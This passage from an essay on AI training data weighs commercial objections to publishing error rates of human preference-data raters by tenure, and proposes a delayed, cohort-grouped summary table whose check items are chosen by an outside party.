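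The commercial objection to publishing is that preference data is valuable property. Among the six families that Chalkidis audited, only Claude's developer had released any of its preference data, and that came from its early work. OpenAI had published two datasets, but they came from projects before InstructGPT. Prompts and answers might help a competitor train a model, but a table of error rates by tenure contains neither, so the objection to publishing one is much weaker.

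A better commercial argument for secrecy is that publishing could help competitors. A developer that found its experienced workers were no more accurate than its new ones could save a lot of money, and publishing the result would let its competitors make the same saving. Contractors that charge extra for experienced people would lose business if experience turned out to add nothing, so outsiders should be wary of any figures these contractors choose to release.

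A summary table could meet most of these objections. The developer would group raters by the quarter they started and publish each group's misses and false alarms on check items at several levels of tenure, with at least 20 people behind every figure. It would give separate figures for raters who later left, since the average for those who remain can rise without anyone learning. Publishing a year or two late would make the table less useful to competitors, who would by then be hiring for different tasks. The developer could still make its raters look good by choosing easy check items, so someone outside the company should choose them.
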